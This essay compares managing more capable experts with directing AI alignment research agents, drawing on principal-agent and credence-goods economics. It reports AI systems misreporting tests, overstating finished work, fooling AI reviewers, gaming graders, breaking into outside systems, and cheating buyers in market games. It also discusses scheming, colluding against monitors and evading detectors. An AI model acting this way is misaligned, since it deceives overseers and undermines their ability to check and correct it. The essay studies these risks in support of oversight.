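# Managing more capable subordinates as an analogy for directing AI alignment researchers

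## What it means to direct AI researchers who know more than you

AI companies are giving AI systems a growing share of AI safety research. People remain in charge of that research, but the systems may come to know more about it than the people directing them. Patients, ministers, generals and company heads have long been in a similar position, directing experts whose work they could not do and could only partly judge. A director is the person in charge of research done by other people or by machines. An AI research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports research with little step-by-step instruction.

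A case from August 2026 shows the director's position. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was about to publish an assessment of the risk that its own systems would cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal message channels, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Mythos 5 finished the review in 24 minutes. The review began by noting the conflict of interest in having a Claude model judge an assessment of Claude models, then called the draft candid and largely faithful. It also said that one passage was more reassuring than the full record supported, that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and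 that the company had blacked out an incident that would have told readers a good deal. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed the review as a section of its *Risk Report* (2026).

No employee could have searched that much material in 24 minutes, so whoever received the review could not have written it. The criticisms are still fairly easy to check, since each points to a passage or an event that a person can look up. The favourable verdict is much harder to check, because a person would have to repeat the whole search to confirm that nothing important was missing.

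### Alignment research and its automation

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the field into empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical researchers run experiments, for instance to find out which training methods raise a model's score on an honesty test. Conceptual researchers try to work out what "aligned" should mean and how to measure it. Direct alignment work is engineering on a particular system, such as auditing its training data or monitoring it while it learns.

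Cotton-Barratt expects empirical research to be the easiest of these to automate, because it needs much the same skills as AI research in general. Conceptual research is harder because it has no verifiable signal of progress. He counts designing tests as conceptual, although in current practice it is part of the experimental work, and often the hardest part. If he is right, companies may have plenty of machine-run experiments well before machines can reliably determine what those experiments should measure.

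In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then co-lead of a team at OpenAI, described a plan to train an AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability, give it as many tasks as possible, and then ask it how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Aligning the automated researcher itself was a key part of the plan. The usual reason for automating alignment research is speed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) presents automation as a way for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build its own successors.

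### The staged plan

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, who are critical of the handover, describe in detail how it might go in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They model AI development as a sequence of generations, each more capable than the last. Many copies of generation N work with human researchers on ways to align generation N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that generation N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). The estimate has to be calibrated, so that when assessors give systems a 95 per cent chance of being safe, about 95 in 100 of them are. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys generation N+1, which then helps assess generation N+2.

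The plan needs a first generation that is not scheming, because everything later depends on its work. The step in ability between generations must also stay small enough for generation N to align generation N+1. And each assessment has to cover whether anyone will be able to judge the new generation's own research well enough to assess the generation after it. Risk accumulates with each handover. If, purely for illustration, every handover carried an independent 2 per cent chance of letting a scheming system through, the chance of at least one such failure in ten handovers would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent.

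In the early stage, people set the targets and the broad direction. AI research agents optimise against the chosen measures, build test environments and monitor other models' outputs, and people assemble the evidence. Companies already work in roughly this way. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from the model's training. The earlier Opus 4.7 summarised them and rated every summary for surprising or worrying behaviour, and several researchers read summaries and related transcripts. Two other models then probed Opus 4.8 in about 2,600 simulated sessions, while a separate model scored its conduct on several dozen dimensions. The training review's most notable finding was that Opus 4.8 mentioned graders and hidden tests more often than its predecessors. In about 0.1 per cent of training episodes, it speculated about satisfying a grader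 in ways that departed from the stated intent of the task. At this stage, people decide what such a finding implies about the model in ordinary use.

Later, AI research agents propose the research programmes and the measures of success, and increasingly write the safety assessments, which may drift towards concepts that people do not recognise. People evaluate the results, steer at a high level and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare this human role to a funding body evaluating the outputs of a research grant. The comparison fits in that a grant officer did not do the experiments, reads what the laboratory sends, and influences the work largely by deciding what to fund next. It fits less well on timing, because a funding body that accepts a wrong result can often wait for other scientists to correct it, whereas an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy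 a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake.

People might not keep even this role. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), AI researchers described a similar path for AI research in general, from systems that handle sub-tasks under human direction to systems that run complete research cycles. One participant expected that "the human will become the bottleneck" at that point, and that companies would try to remove the humans.

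### Hidden action and hidden information

*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) describes relations of this kind as having two parties, an agent and a principal. The agent chooses among actions that affect the welfare of both. The principal, on whose behalf the agent acts, decides in advance how to pay the agent based on the results the principal can observe. "Agent" in this sense covers a physician, a tenant farmer or a company's managers, and an AI research agent is at most one more example. The relation becomes a problem when the two parties have unequal information, which can happen in two ways.

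With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent does, and the outcome depends partly on chance. If the outcome depended on the action alone, the principal could infer the action from the outcome. In Arrow's model, greater effort raises the probability of exceeding any given level of success without guaranteeing it. For example, a postdoctoral researcher might say she ran a control experiment three times when she ran it once. Her finding may still be right, and if another laboratory fails to reproduce it a year later, there may be other causes, so the head of the group learns little about her diligence either way.

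Directors already face the same difficulty with AI systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a case where the model said it had tested a piece of work end to end when it had not. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes systems that stop early, claim to have finished and fail to mention problems, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Directors have the most reason to rely on the system's own report for these tasks.

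With hidden information, the agent has observed something the principal has not. The principal may watch the action and still not know whether it was the right one. For example, a doctoral student who has spent six months with an instrument throws out one day's readings because she has learned that the instrument drifts in damp weather. Her supervisor sees her do it but cannot tell whether her reason is good judgement or a convenient excuse. A director is in the same position when an AI research agent reads ten thousand transcripts and selects twenty for the director to read.

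Modern definitions usually add a conflict of interest. In CORE Econ's *Market successes and failures*, an economics textbook, a hidden action is a problem for the principal when the principal and agent want different things from it. This condition is too narrow for research, because an agent can also make mistakes it doesn't know about, and it cannot disclose those under any contract. Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside and still expect AI research agents to make systematic errors that neither the agents nor their human reviewers notice.

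### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much these problems matter depends on the task. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and competent judges agree on whether an attempt meets them. In a research group, proving a theorem is crisp, and so is writing code that runs an experiment as specified. A fuzzy task has criteria that are hard to state, and competent judges may disagree, as they do about what a paper's results imply. Bowkis and colleagues take this distinction from Leike. It does not exactly match the distinction between tasks that are easy and difficult to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, though they find it hard to say what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

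Research directors often have to choose between proposals, a fuzzy task on which experts often disagree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals that an AI system had written. Four researchers scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The estimated rate at which they agreed on the better of two proposals was 53 per cent before discussion, barely above chance. Among judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, it was 68 per cent. Some of the disagreement arose because researchers had misread a proposal the first time, and some was about whether a technique would work. The figures measure agreement, so they don't show which researchers were right, but they suggest that if a director asks one expert which project to back, another expert might well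 give the opposite answer.

Judging a whole safety report is no easier. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument using non-public material and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion.

Parts of alignment research are much crisper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI research agents work on reducing failures that have public benchmarks, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods outperformed those of experienced researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner argue that this work is comparatively safe to automate because fixes are scored on a benchmark rather than judged by a fallible person. That is true of the fixes, but somebody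 still has to make the fuzzy judgment of whether the benchmark measures deception.

The two-way split is also coarse. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares it to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. Some work is hard to check only because checking is expensive, and a director can solve that with money or machines. Money does not help in the same way when no expert knows what a correct answer would look like.

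### Three gaps in capability

"More capable" can mean that a subordinate knows more than the director, works faster or reasons better. These gaps call for different remedies.

A director who merely knows less than the researchers can ask for an explanation and, given time, follow it, or can ask a second expert. Human managers routinely face this gap, for example when they hire a lawyer or run a laboratory with several specialities. Arrow calls the physician's superior knowledge the basis of the relationship with the patient.

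When a subordinate works faster than the director, the director could judge any single piece of the work but wouldn't have time to judge all of it. In September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic looked for further cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, Claude reviewed them, and the company reported no other incident as severe as the four it already knew about. One person reading a transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read them all.

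Sampling is the natural remedy, but what it reveals depends on where the sample comes from. In the contractor episode that The Next Web reported, Claude Sonnet 5 searched about 133 million exchanges for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the 62 that did not, along with a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged transcripts exposes false alarms, but someone also has to read a sample of what the model passed to find what it missed.

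Managers of people face only a milder form of the speed gap. The head of a thousand-person laboratory cannot read everything it produces either, but that output comes from a thousand different people, many of whom read one another's work, and managers at several levels each read some of it.

If the subordinate reasons better, an explanation may not help, because the director cannot follow the argument however long it takes. When people manage subordinates cleverer than themselves, a patient expert can usually still make the main steps clear. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists achievements that involve more than one of these gaps. The model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting a known proof so that a computer can check every step. That is mainly a feat of speed, and the director does not have to follow the proof because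 the computer checks it. The model also solved two open problems in black hole physics, where it had no known proof to rewrite.

Humans are still ahead of AI systems in some respects. On the benchmark that Baig and colleagues built from the clearest human preferences between proposals, human agreement was about 77 per cent, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the human choice 60 per cent of the time. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as "far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers. A director in late 2026 may therefore have better judgement about which question to ask than the system that answers it within the hour. The long experience of managing experts is most relevant where the system knows more than the director. It is less relevant where the system is faster, and it offers little guidance where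 the system reasons much better.

### The director's means of control

A director who cannot do the work can still choose who does it, as when a university appoints a professor or a company picks a model for a project. The director can also keep some decisions and delegate others, for example by choosing the problem and letting the expert choose the method. The director can reward good work, with salaries, promotions and grants for people, and with the scores used to train AI systems. The director can check the results or, if they cannot understand them, check whether the expert followed a sound procedure. Finally, the director can instil values, so that the expert does the right thing when nobody is checking.

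Arrow's theory is mostly about reward, but he acknowledged that it explains little of ordinary practice. The physician and patient fit his model almost perfectly, yet the physician's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers. Malpractice liability ties physicians' rewards to results to some extent, but not for ordinary shortcomings. According to Arrow, physicians do their duty largely because of a system of ethics they absorb during their education, backed by formal punishments and reputation. Anthropic attempts something similar when it trains Claude towards the values in a written constitution.

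## The argument that an ignorant client cannot outsource research

John Wentworth (2023) argues in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* that the main bottleneck is the client's own lack of understanding of what they are asking for. Most plans for automating alignment research try to make the AI system a more capable or more honest expert, which he argues does not remove this bottleneck.

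He starts with a comic video in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all strictly perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that nobody can draw them. The client concludes that the job is possible in principle. She knows every word in her order but not enough geometry to see that it makes no sense. An expert with such a client may quietly do something sensible, or guess wrongly at what she wants. The expert may also deliver something that looks right to her, hide its defects and get paid.

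Wentworth thinks the video is too optimistic because it opens with a competent and honest expert already in the room. A client who knows nothing of the subject could as easily have hired a pretender, as an heir might when hiring someone to run the family firm. Wentworth borrows here from the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who argues in *Great Hackers* (2004) that a car company cannot make its cars beautiful just by hiring a great designer, because managers without taste cannot recognise one. Portfolios do not help them, and awards and past jobs mostly follow fashion and connections. Graham calls this the design paradox, and he advises non-programmers who want to manage programmers to give up.

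Graham's essay also shows that expertise is not always enough to recognize a good programmer. Graham thought Trevor Blackwell was an idiot when they first met, but later came to consider him a great programmer. He concludes that the only way to judge programmers is to work with them. For design, though, he asks only that the manager have taste and be the company's most demanding user, a standard a manager can meet without being able to draw a car.

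With an AI system, the client chooses which behaviour to train or prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more common. Raters who cannot tell expert writing about alignment from a confident imitation will reward both.

The client may also misread what the expert produces. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of the plan it just proposed. The model produces text likely to follow that question on the internet. A colleague inspects its internal workings and finds no deception, only text prediction. The boss then decides to trust the answer, even though it has no bearing on whether the plan is good. The example dates from the time of GPT-3, and Wentworth expected real mistakes to be subtler.

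In each of these cases the client also fails to notice that anything has gone wrong. Engineers usually improve a design by seeing what breaks and fixing it, but a client who sees nothing broken cannot do this. The argument depends most heavily on the premise that the client doesn't notice failures. If she did, she could reword the order or replace the expert, however little she knew at the start.

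Better interfaces would help somewhat. Wentworth gives the example of an aircraft with identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear. Pilots kept confusing them until someone put a small rubber wheel on the gear lever. But whoever designs the interface has to know which mistakes to prevent, which takes the expertise the client lacks. Wentworth's main remedy is for the client to learn the subject. He expects partial knowledge to help in proportion. A boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to catch the error, though still not likely enough to be reassuring. He offers no measurements to support this. He grants that people sometimes know just enough to do damage, and blames overconfidence rather than knowledge, but a director who learns a little may well become overconfident too.

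### Checking work and producing it

The usual reply is that people can often judge work they could not have done. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who described OpenAI's plan for an automated alignment researcher, gives the example of a large codebase. People miss many of the bugs in it, but if a second model points out a suspected bug, they can tell whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it. On this view, the client needs only enough understanding to follow a correct criticism, which is much less than she would need to write the code.

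A later review of Wentworth's essay adds that a world where this principle mostly failed would be peculiar, because someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing people than someone with a wrong solution.

Critics have also pointed to large projects whose results anyone could see. President Kennedy did not need to understand rocketry to know whether astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. A clinical trial can show people who could not have designed a vaccine that it works. Louis XV, by contrast, could have offered a fortune for a smallpox vaccine, but people in his time had no standard way to tell whether a medicine worked.

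Wentworth regards this as a central disagreement with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he writes that his views would mostly match Christiano's if he thought verifying solutions was generally easy.

Leike's example covers only reports that a bug exists, which a person can confirm when they are correct. A report that the code has no bugs is much harder to confirm, and so is the favourable verdict in Claude Mythos 5's review of Anthropic's risk assessment. Defenders of delegation answer that a company can have other AI systems search for flaws, so that people only have to judge the flaws those systems find. If these systems find nothing, that is some evidence that the work is sound, provided they would report any flaws they found and do not share the blind spots of the system that did the work.

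Selecting research by how good it looks to a reviewer makes the difficulty worse. A commenter on Leike's proposal *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that rewarding research for looking promising to a human reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has described something similar in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models' write-ups sometimes convinced AI reviewers that they had done work they had not, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs in which the models cheated accomplished less but looked better, so a reviewer's rating could be a poor guide to progress. These are one researcher's observations on unusually hard tasks, not a controlled comparison, but they suggest that adding a reviewer does not by itself make checking reliable.

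Wentworth imagines the client in the video proposing to commission a method for verifying the drawing, and then to verify that method, instead of studying lines and colours herself. She is no better able to judge the method than the drawing, and he thinks she should go and draw some lines on paper. His critic replied that she could look at a few sketches and say which one she meant, but agreed that alignment has no equivalent of looking at a sketch and that bad solutions can seem intuitively compelling.

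### Products that no single person could design

Another objection is that Wentworth's argument would also rule out things people already do. No individual could design an iPhone or a modern airliner, yet the heads of Apple and Boeing direct people who build them. AI engineers routinely use ideas from other laboratories' papers that they would have struggled to come up with themselves.

Wentworth replied that a director must be able to do any single piece of the work, down to the level of standard parts, but not all of it. He guessed that Steve Jobs roughly met this test at Apple and that his successor, Tim Cook, did not, and he saw this as a major reason why Apple had not produced another product as important. He thought Boeing's aircraft were probably far from the best possible. He also thought that when outsourcing works, usually the client could have done the job, wanted only to keep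 up appearances, or was buying something standardised. Medicine works partly because other doctors can tell when a doctor is making mistakes, even though patients often cannot.

Wentworth's example is an uncle in the septic business who commissioned an app to keep track of customers and got a slow, buggy one. The example partly counts against Wentworth's argument, because the uncle noticed these faults. He lacked a way to pick a competent developer, and the money to keep paying for whole apps until he found one. Studies of whether managers who know the work get better results are a sounder guide than the claims about Apple and Boeing, which are impressions of famous companies. But alignment does lack the safeguard that Wentworth sees in medicine. When the experienced safety researchers in Baig and colleagues' study first scored proposals alone, they agreed on which of two was better barely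 more often than they would have by chance.

### Training for good reasoning

A developer might also make up for the client's ignorance by training an AI system to give correct answers and explain them as usefully as possible for the audience. This would address the danger of misreading, but the review of Wentworth's essay raises two problems. Amateurs in alignment cannot easily test whether explanations that were sound in training stay sound when the subject is alignment. And a reckless company might consult its AI system and go ahead with a reckless plan.

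Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of such plans, put the training problem more sharply in the comments on Joshua Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). Suppose that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had wanted an AI to say honestly whether the foundation's forecast of human-level AI around 2050 was groundless, but that whenever the foundation held an essay contest on its own errors, the judges gave the prize to a reassuring essay. An AI trained on those judges' verdicts would learn to reassure. This objection is called "garbage in, garbage out".

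Clymer argued in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) that graders do not need to have correct opinions if they can recognise good ways of improving opinions. They would score an AI research agent on how it responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties. The questions would be ones they have no strong views on, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment, and not ones such as whether guns should be legal. Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions and then give them a hard question. The agents would do the equivalent of many months of research and debate, and the developers would take their combined answer. Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who influence where the stone goes without placing it on the target.

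The method depends on good habits carrying over from work that people can grade to work that they cannot. Clymer proposes that developers test part of this by leaving everything after 2020 out of the training data and seeing how much of the alignment research done since then the agents can discover. Success would show that the agents can find results they have not seen, but not that they report honestly when nobody can catch them. Clymer admits that an agent aiming at human approval could look truthful in training and become less so later. One commenter added that an agent might be able to tell original research from problems that people already know how to grade, unless developers severely restricted what it knew.

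Clymer hopes that agents will monitor one another and correct any drift, but he concedes that people must first rule out serious misalignment. A participant in the earlier discussion doubted that people would know when they had ruled it out. If developers train a model until a scheming detector stops flagging it, they may have removed the scheming or only the signs of it. Another participant suggested using the detector only to reject models and start again with a different method, because a test becomes unreliable much faster when models are trained directly against it.

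### Research that people can evaluate

Wentworth treats the client as ignorant of alignment as a whole. Joe Carlsmith, in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), argues that people can evaluate some parts of alignment much better than others. Some AI research consists of raising a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In physics or biology, people must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what it implies, but they have a good record of doing so because further experiments and mathematics settle many disputes. In philosophy or long-range forecasting, people mostly have to rely on thinking and arguing, and their disagreements last.

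Alignment includes work of all these kinds. Reducing how often a model cheats on a test means improving a number, many experiments on models resemble biology, and judging an overall strategy for a system nobody has built is closer to philosophy. Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" only for work that neither experiments nor formal methods can help evaluate. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count, because people could test its predictions.

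He would therefore automate empirical research first, then use it to find better ways of judging other research. Automated researchers could, for instance, run many experiments on which forms of AI assistance help people reach correct verdicts. He also expects companies to work on evaluation for commercial reasons, since they need to solve it to automate biology or product design, though the solutions may come too late for alignment.

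A critic objected that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. Published figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers include about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. The critic believes the shorter figure measures how fast the chemical diffuses out of the gap between cells. Repeating both experiments would give the same two numbers and leave the mistaken assumption in place. Carlsmith answered that once an AI system proposes this explanation, people can test it. The critic still worried about how anyone would know that the system had not left out other such explanations. Carlsmith thinks this problem is no worse in alignment than in other sciences, at least for systems that are not scheming.

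People can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of research. Someone who cannot follow a textbook on string theory may still have good reason to trust the professors who wrote it. Carlsmith notes that if people could ever solve alignment without help from AI, they must be able to recognise a solution. But that solution would come from colleagues they had reason to think were trying to do good research, and people have less such evidence about AI systems.

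### Conditions for relying on work that nobody can check

In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, 2026), Greenblatt accepts that people will eventually have to rely on research they cannot check, and asks what would make this safer. Deferring here means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. The systems must not scheme. They must also pursue people's interests faithfully on long, confusing tasks, show judgement comparable to that of top human experts, and keep these qualities through the equivalent of decades of work. Greenblatt would defer to systems that are only slightly more capable than the task requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme.

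Developers would use behavioural tests to look for these qualities, after ruling out reasons the tests might mislead, such as a model behaving differently because it recognises a test. Developers would still need the tests to show that models also behave well on work nobody can grade.

Greenblatt mainly hopes that a good enough first generation of AI systems would make the next one wiser and better aligned, and so on, a process he calls a "Basin of Good Deference". If this is right, the work could succeed even if the client missed mistakes, because the AI systems would find and correct them. He puts the chance of success at perhaps more than 90 per cent, given a good start and a lead of about a month over outside dangers, but he is unsure how the basin works or how hard it is to reach. Wentworth's ignorant client would still have to judge whether the first generation was good enough, which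 would be one very large judgement instead of many smaller ones.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Researchers could test Wentworth's claim about partial knowledge by planting errors in AI-written alignment papers and giving them to readers who know different amounts about the subject. His remedy would gain support if the more knowledgeable readers found more of the errors. But if readers' confidence rose faster with knowledge than their success at finding errors, a little study might make a director easier to fool.

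Clymer and Greenblatt both rely on honest work carrying over from tasks that people can check to tasks that they cannot. In April 2026 Greenblatt gave about a 70 per cent chance that the overselling and cheating he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks about as hard to check, relative to the models' abilities, as his own. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks so hard to check that human experts often disagree. Wentworth's critics will have a much stronger case if it disappears on those tasks too. If it disappears only where people can catch it, directors will see their AI research agents improve while the work they are least able to judge stays unreliable.

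## Choosing an expert whose work you cannot judge

A director's first means of control is choosing who will do the work. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and has no trusted adult to help. The child must hire someone to run the company, invest the fortune and make the decisions a parent would, such as which school the child attends. The child has no résumés or references to consult, so they have to design their own interview or work trial.

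Three kinds of people apply. Saints want to look after the child's long-term interests. Sycophants do whatever pleases the child now, or follow the letter of the instructions regardless of the consequences. Schemers want the company for their own purposes.

The child could ask the applicants to explain their plans and hire the one who makes the most sense, but a terrible plan may sound good to an eight-year-old. The child could show how they would make each decision and hire the adult whose decisions are most like theirs, but a company run the way a child would run it will probably fail. The child could also let several applicants take turns running everything and keep the one whose turn went best, but a sycophant would do well in this trial, and so would a schemer who planned to change course once hired.

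A trial is informative only if some kinds of applicant are more likely to pass than others. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are saints and everyone passes. A child who then picks at random has a 20 per cent chance of hiring a saint, the same as before the trial. But if five of the saints fail because they told the child something unwelcome, the chance of picking a saint from those who passed drops to 15 in 95, or about 16 per cent.

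In Cotra's analogy, the hiring process stands for training, in which developers search for a model that performs well and judge it mainly by its outward behaviour. Cotra reports that optimists think the analogy treats models too much like people. They doubt that models will have long-term goals at all, and they expect models' honesty to carry over to work that people cannot check. The child also has no control over who applies, whereas developers partly determine through training how many saints there are to choose from.

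### Credence goods

Economists have studied adults in a milder version of the child's position. A shopper can inspect clothes before buying them, and a drinker knows whether a wine is good after tasting it. But even after a car is running again, its owner may not know whether it needed the part that the mechanic replaced. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni called such purchases credence goods. A 2006 survey by Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer defines them as purchases in which the buyer doesn't know what they need. The buyer can see how well things turned out but not whether the expert chose the right service.

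*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) uses car repair to explain three ways an expert can cheat a buyer who cannot judge the work. In overtreatment, the mechanic replaces more parts than the car needs. In undertreatment, the mechanic does too little and the car still doesn't work properly. In overcharging, the repair is appropriate but the bill includes work that nobody did, such as changing a filter. The equivalents for an AI research agent would be running a hundred experiments when five would have answered the question, skimming transcripts it was supposed to audit, and reporting a check it never made.

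Dulleck and colleagues tested which safeguards help by having 936 students play a market game for 16 rounds, in groups of four sellers and four buyers. Each buyer had a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and did not know which. Solving it was worth 10 points to the buyer. Sellers first posted prices for two treatments, one that cost them 6 points to provide and solved either problem, and one that cost them 2 and solved only the small one. The seller then learned which problem the buyer had and chose a treatment. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

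If sellers are purely selfish and no rules constrain them, they should always give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price. The cheap treatment works half the time, so it is worth 5 points on average, and a buyer who expects this should pay no more than 3. A seller who charges 3 earns only 1 point, less than the 1.6 for staying out, so nobody should trade.

The experimenters varied four conditions. Under liability, sellers had to solve the problem. Under verifiability, they had to bill for the treatment they actually gave. With reputation, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and with competition, they could choose among all four sellers. In theory, either liability or verifiability alone should make the market perfectly efficient. Under verifiability, a seller can post prices that differ by exactly 4 points, the difference in cost between the treatments, and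 so have no reason to prefer either one.

| Safeguard in force | Buyers who traded | Efficiency | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% | 88% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | impossible | 75% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | impossible |
| Reputation | 63% | 27% | 56% | 62% |
| Competition | 73% | 13% | 73% | 79% |

Only liability made a large difference to efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved. Verifiability failed because only about 4 per cent of the prices sellers posted would have removed their temptation. Competition lowered prices and brought in more buyers, but buyers were undertreated at least as often as without it. Even with no safeguards, 27 per cent of sellers gave the right treatment in every round.

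After each round, the buyers in this game could work out from their earnings whether the treatment had solved the problem, and those who had just been undertreated were much less likely to trade in the next round. A director of alignment research may lack this advantage, and may see nothing wrong for months after accepting a shallow safety audit.

Experts also exploit buyers outside the laboratory. In *Health Services as Credence Goods*, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017) sent one patient, with the same X-ray each time, to 180 Swiss dentists. He had a patch of superficial decay that should not be filled, according to the national guidelines and four reference dentists. Fifty of the dentists (28 per cent) recommended fillings. They proposed between one and six each, and named 13 different teeth in total. Dentists who could offer an earlier appointment were more likely to recommend unnecessary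 work, which suggests that some did so because they had free time in their schedules.

### AI systems as the expert

Two recent experiments put language models in the seller's role. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, had people play a single round against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model instructed to maximise the seller's earnings. Without any rules, 44 to 50 per cent of buyers approached an AI seller, depending on what data the model had received, compared with 66 per cent for human sellers. The buyers' caution was justified, since the model always gave the cheap treatment and charged the higher price. Under a liability rule, about 78 per cent approached either kind of seller.

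Erlei then let human sellers delegate to the model and choose its objective. When buyers could see the chosen objective, groups with no other safeguard earned 74 per cent of the maximum possible income, compared with 52 per cent when buyers could not see it. Many buyers moved to sellers who had instructed the model to maximise the total earnings of both sides.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used GPT-5.1 for both buyers and sellers over 16 rounds. When competition was the only safeguard, sellers given no objective undertreated almost every buyer with a big problem, compared with 73 per cent among the students. A single sentence telling sellers to care only about fairness reduced undertreatment to about 2 per cent. Letting buyers recognise sellers reduced it only to 87 per cent, and verifiability did not reduce it.

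The experimenters told the models to play a role and find a strategy, and reminded them that they had no legal duty to solve the problem, so these rates are a poor guide to how a model treats a real client. The more useful finding is that the seller's objective mattered far more in this game than the safeguards, apart from liability. But the experimenters knew each seller's objective because they had written it into the prompt. A developer who trains a model towards an objective has the same difficulty as the child, because the developer doesn't know whether the model has acquired that objective.

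### Separate diagnosis and second opinions

According to *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, perhaps the simplest safeguard is to have one expert diagnose the problem and another fix it. A mechanic who only diagnoses gains nothing by recommending unnecessary repairs, and the one who does the repairs is allowed to fix only what the first found. This works unless the two collude.

A director can easily divide work between AI research agents in this way. Agents receive training scores instead of the fees that mechanics receive, so the developer would have to make sure that a model that looks for flaws in a safety method gets no reward when the repair looks successful. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra discussed a related arrangement in which one AI system plans, another acts, and the planner may pass on only plans that make sense to a person. This protects the director only to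 the extent that the director can understand the plans. Separating the roles also doesn't prevent honest mistakes in the diagnosis.

Second opinions have done little to help customers in field experiments. On some visits, the patient in the dental study mentioned that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website and was expecting another diagnosis, but this made no significant difference to how often dentists recommended fillings. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020), in *On the value of second opinions*, sent customers with broken computers to 103 German repair shops. Shops fixed 76 per cent of the computers when the customer mentioned no earlier diagnosis and 74 per cent when the customer mentioned one, while the average price rose from 189 to 228 euros. The shops may have guessed that a customer on a second visit would accept whatever they offered, or that the customer knew little about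 computers.

These studies tested whether experts behave better when they hear about a second opinion. Buyers can also compare several opinions themselves. If each dentist independently had a 28 per cent chance of recommending a needless filling, a majority of three would recommend it about 19 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 14 per cent. A director can collect five opinions from AI systems in minutes, at little cost. But these figures hold only if the opinions are independent, and copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

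Cotra describes a deeper disagreement about whether AI systems can check one another. Optimists would reward sycophants, models that seek human approval, for exposing other models' misbehaviour. Pessimists expect most models to be schemers, which do not care about approval and would gain more by cooperating with one another than by helping people.

Buyers can also diagnose the problem themselves, much as Wentworth advises clients to learn the subject. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, gave repair shops laptops that needed only a loose memory module pushed back into place. Customers who passed on a correct but vague guess from a website paid about as much as those who said nothing, while customers who passed on a wrong guess paid substantially more. The website suggested two possible causes, so a real customer could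 not have known which guess was right. This is evidence against revealing a half-informed guess, not against learning the subject. A director could likewise keep their own theory out of the instructions they give an AI research agent, since a sycophantic agent would be inclined to confirm it.

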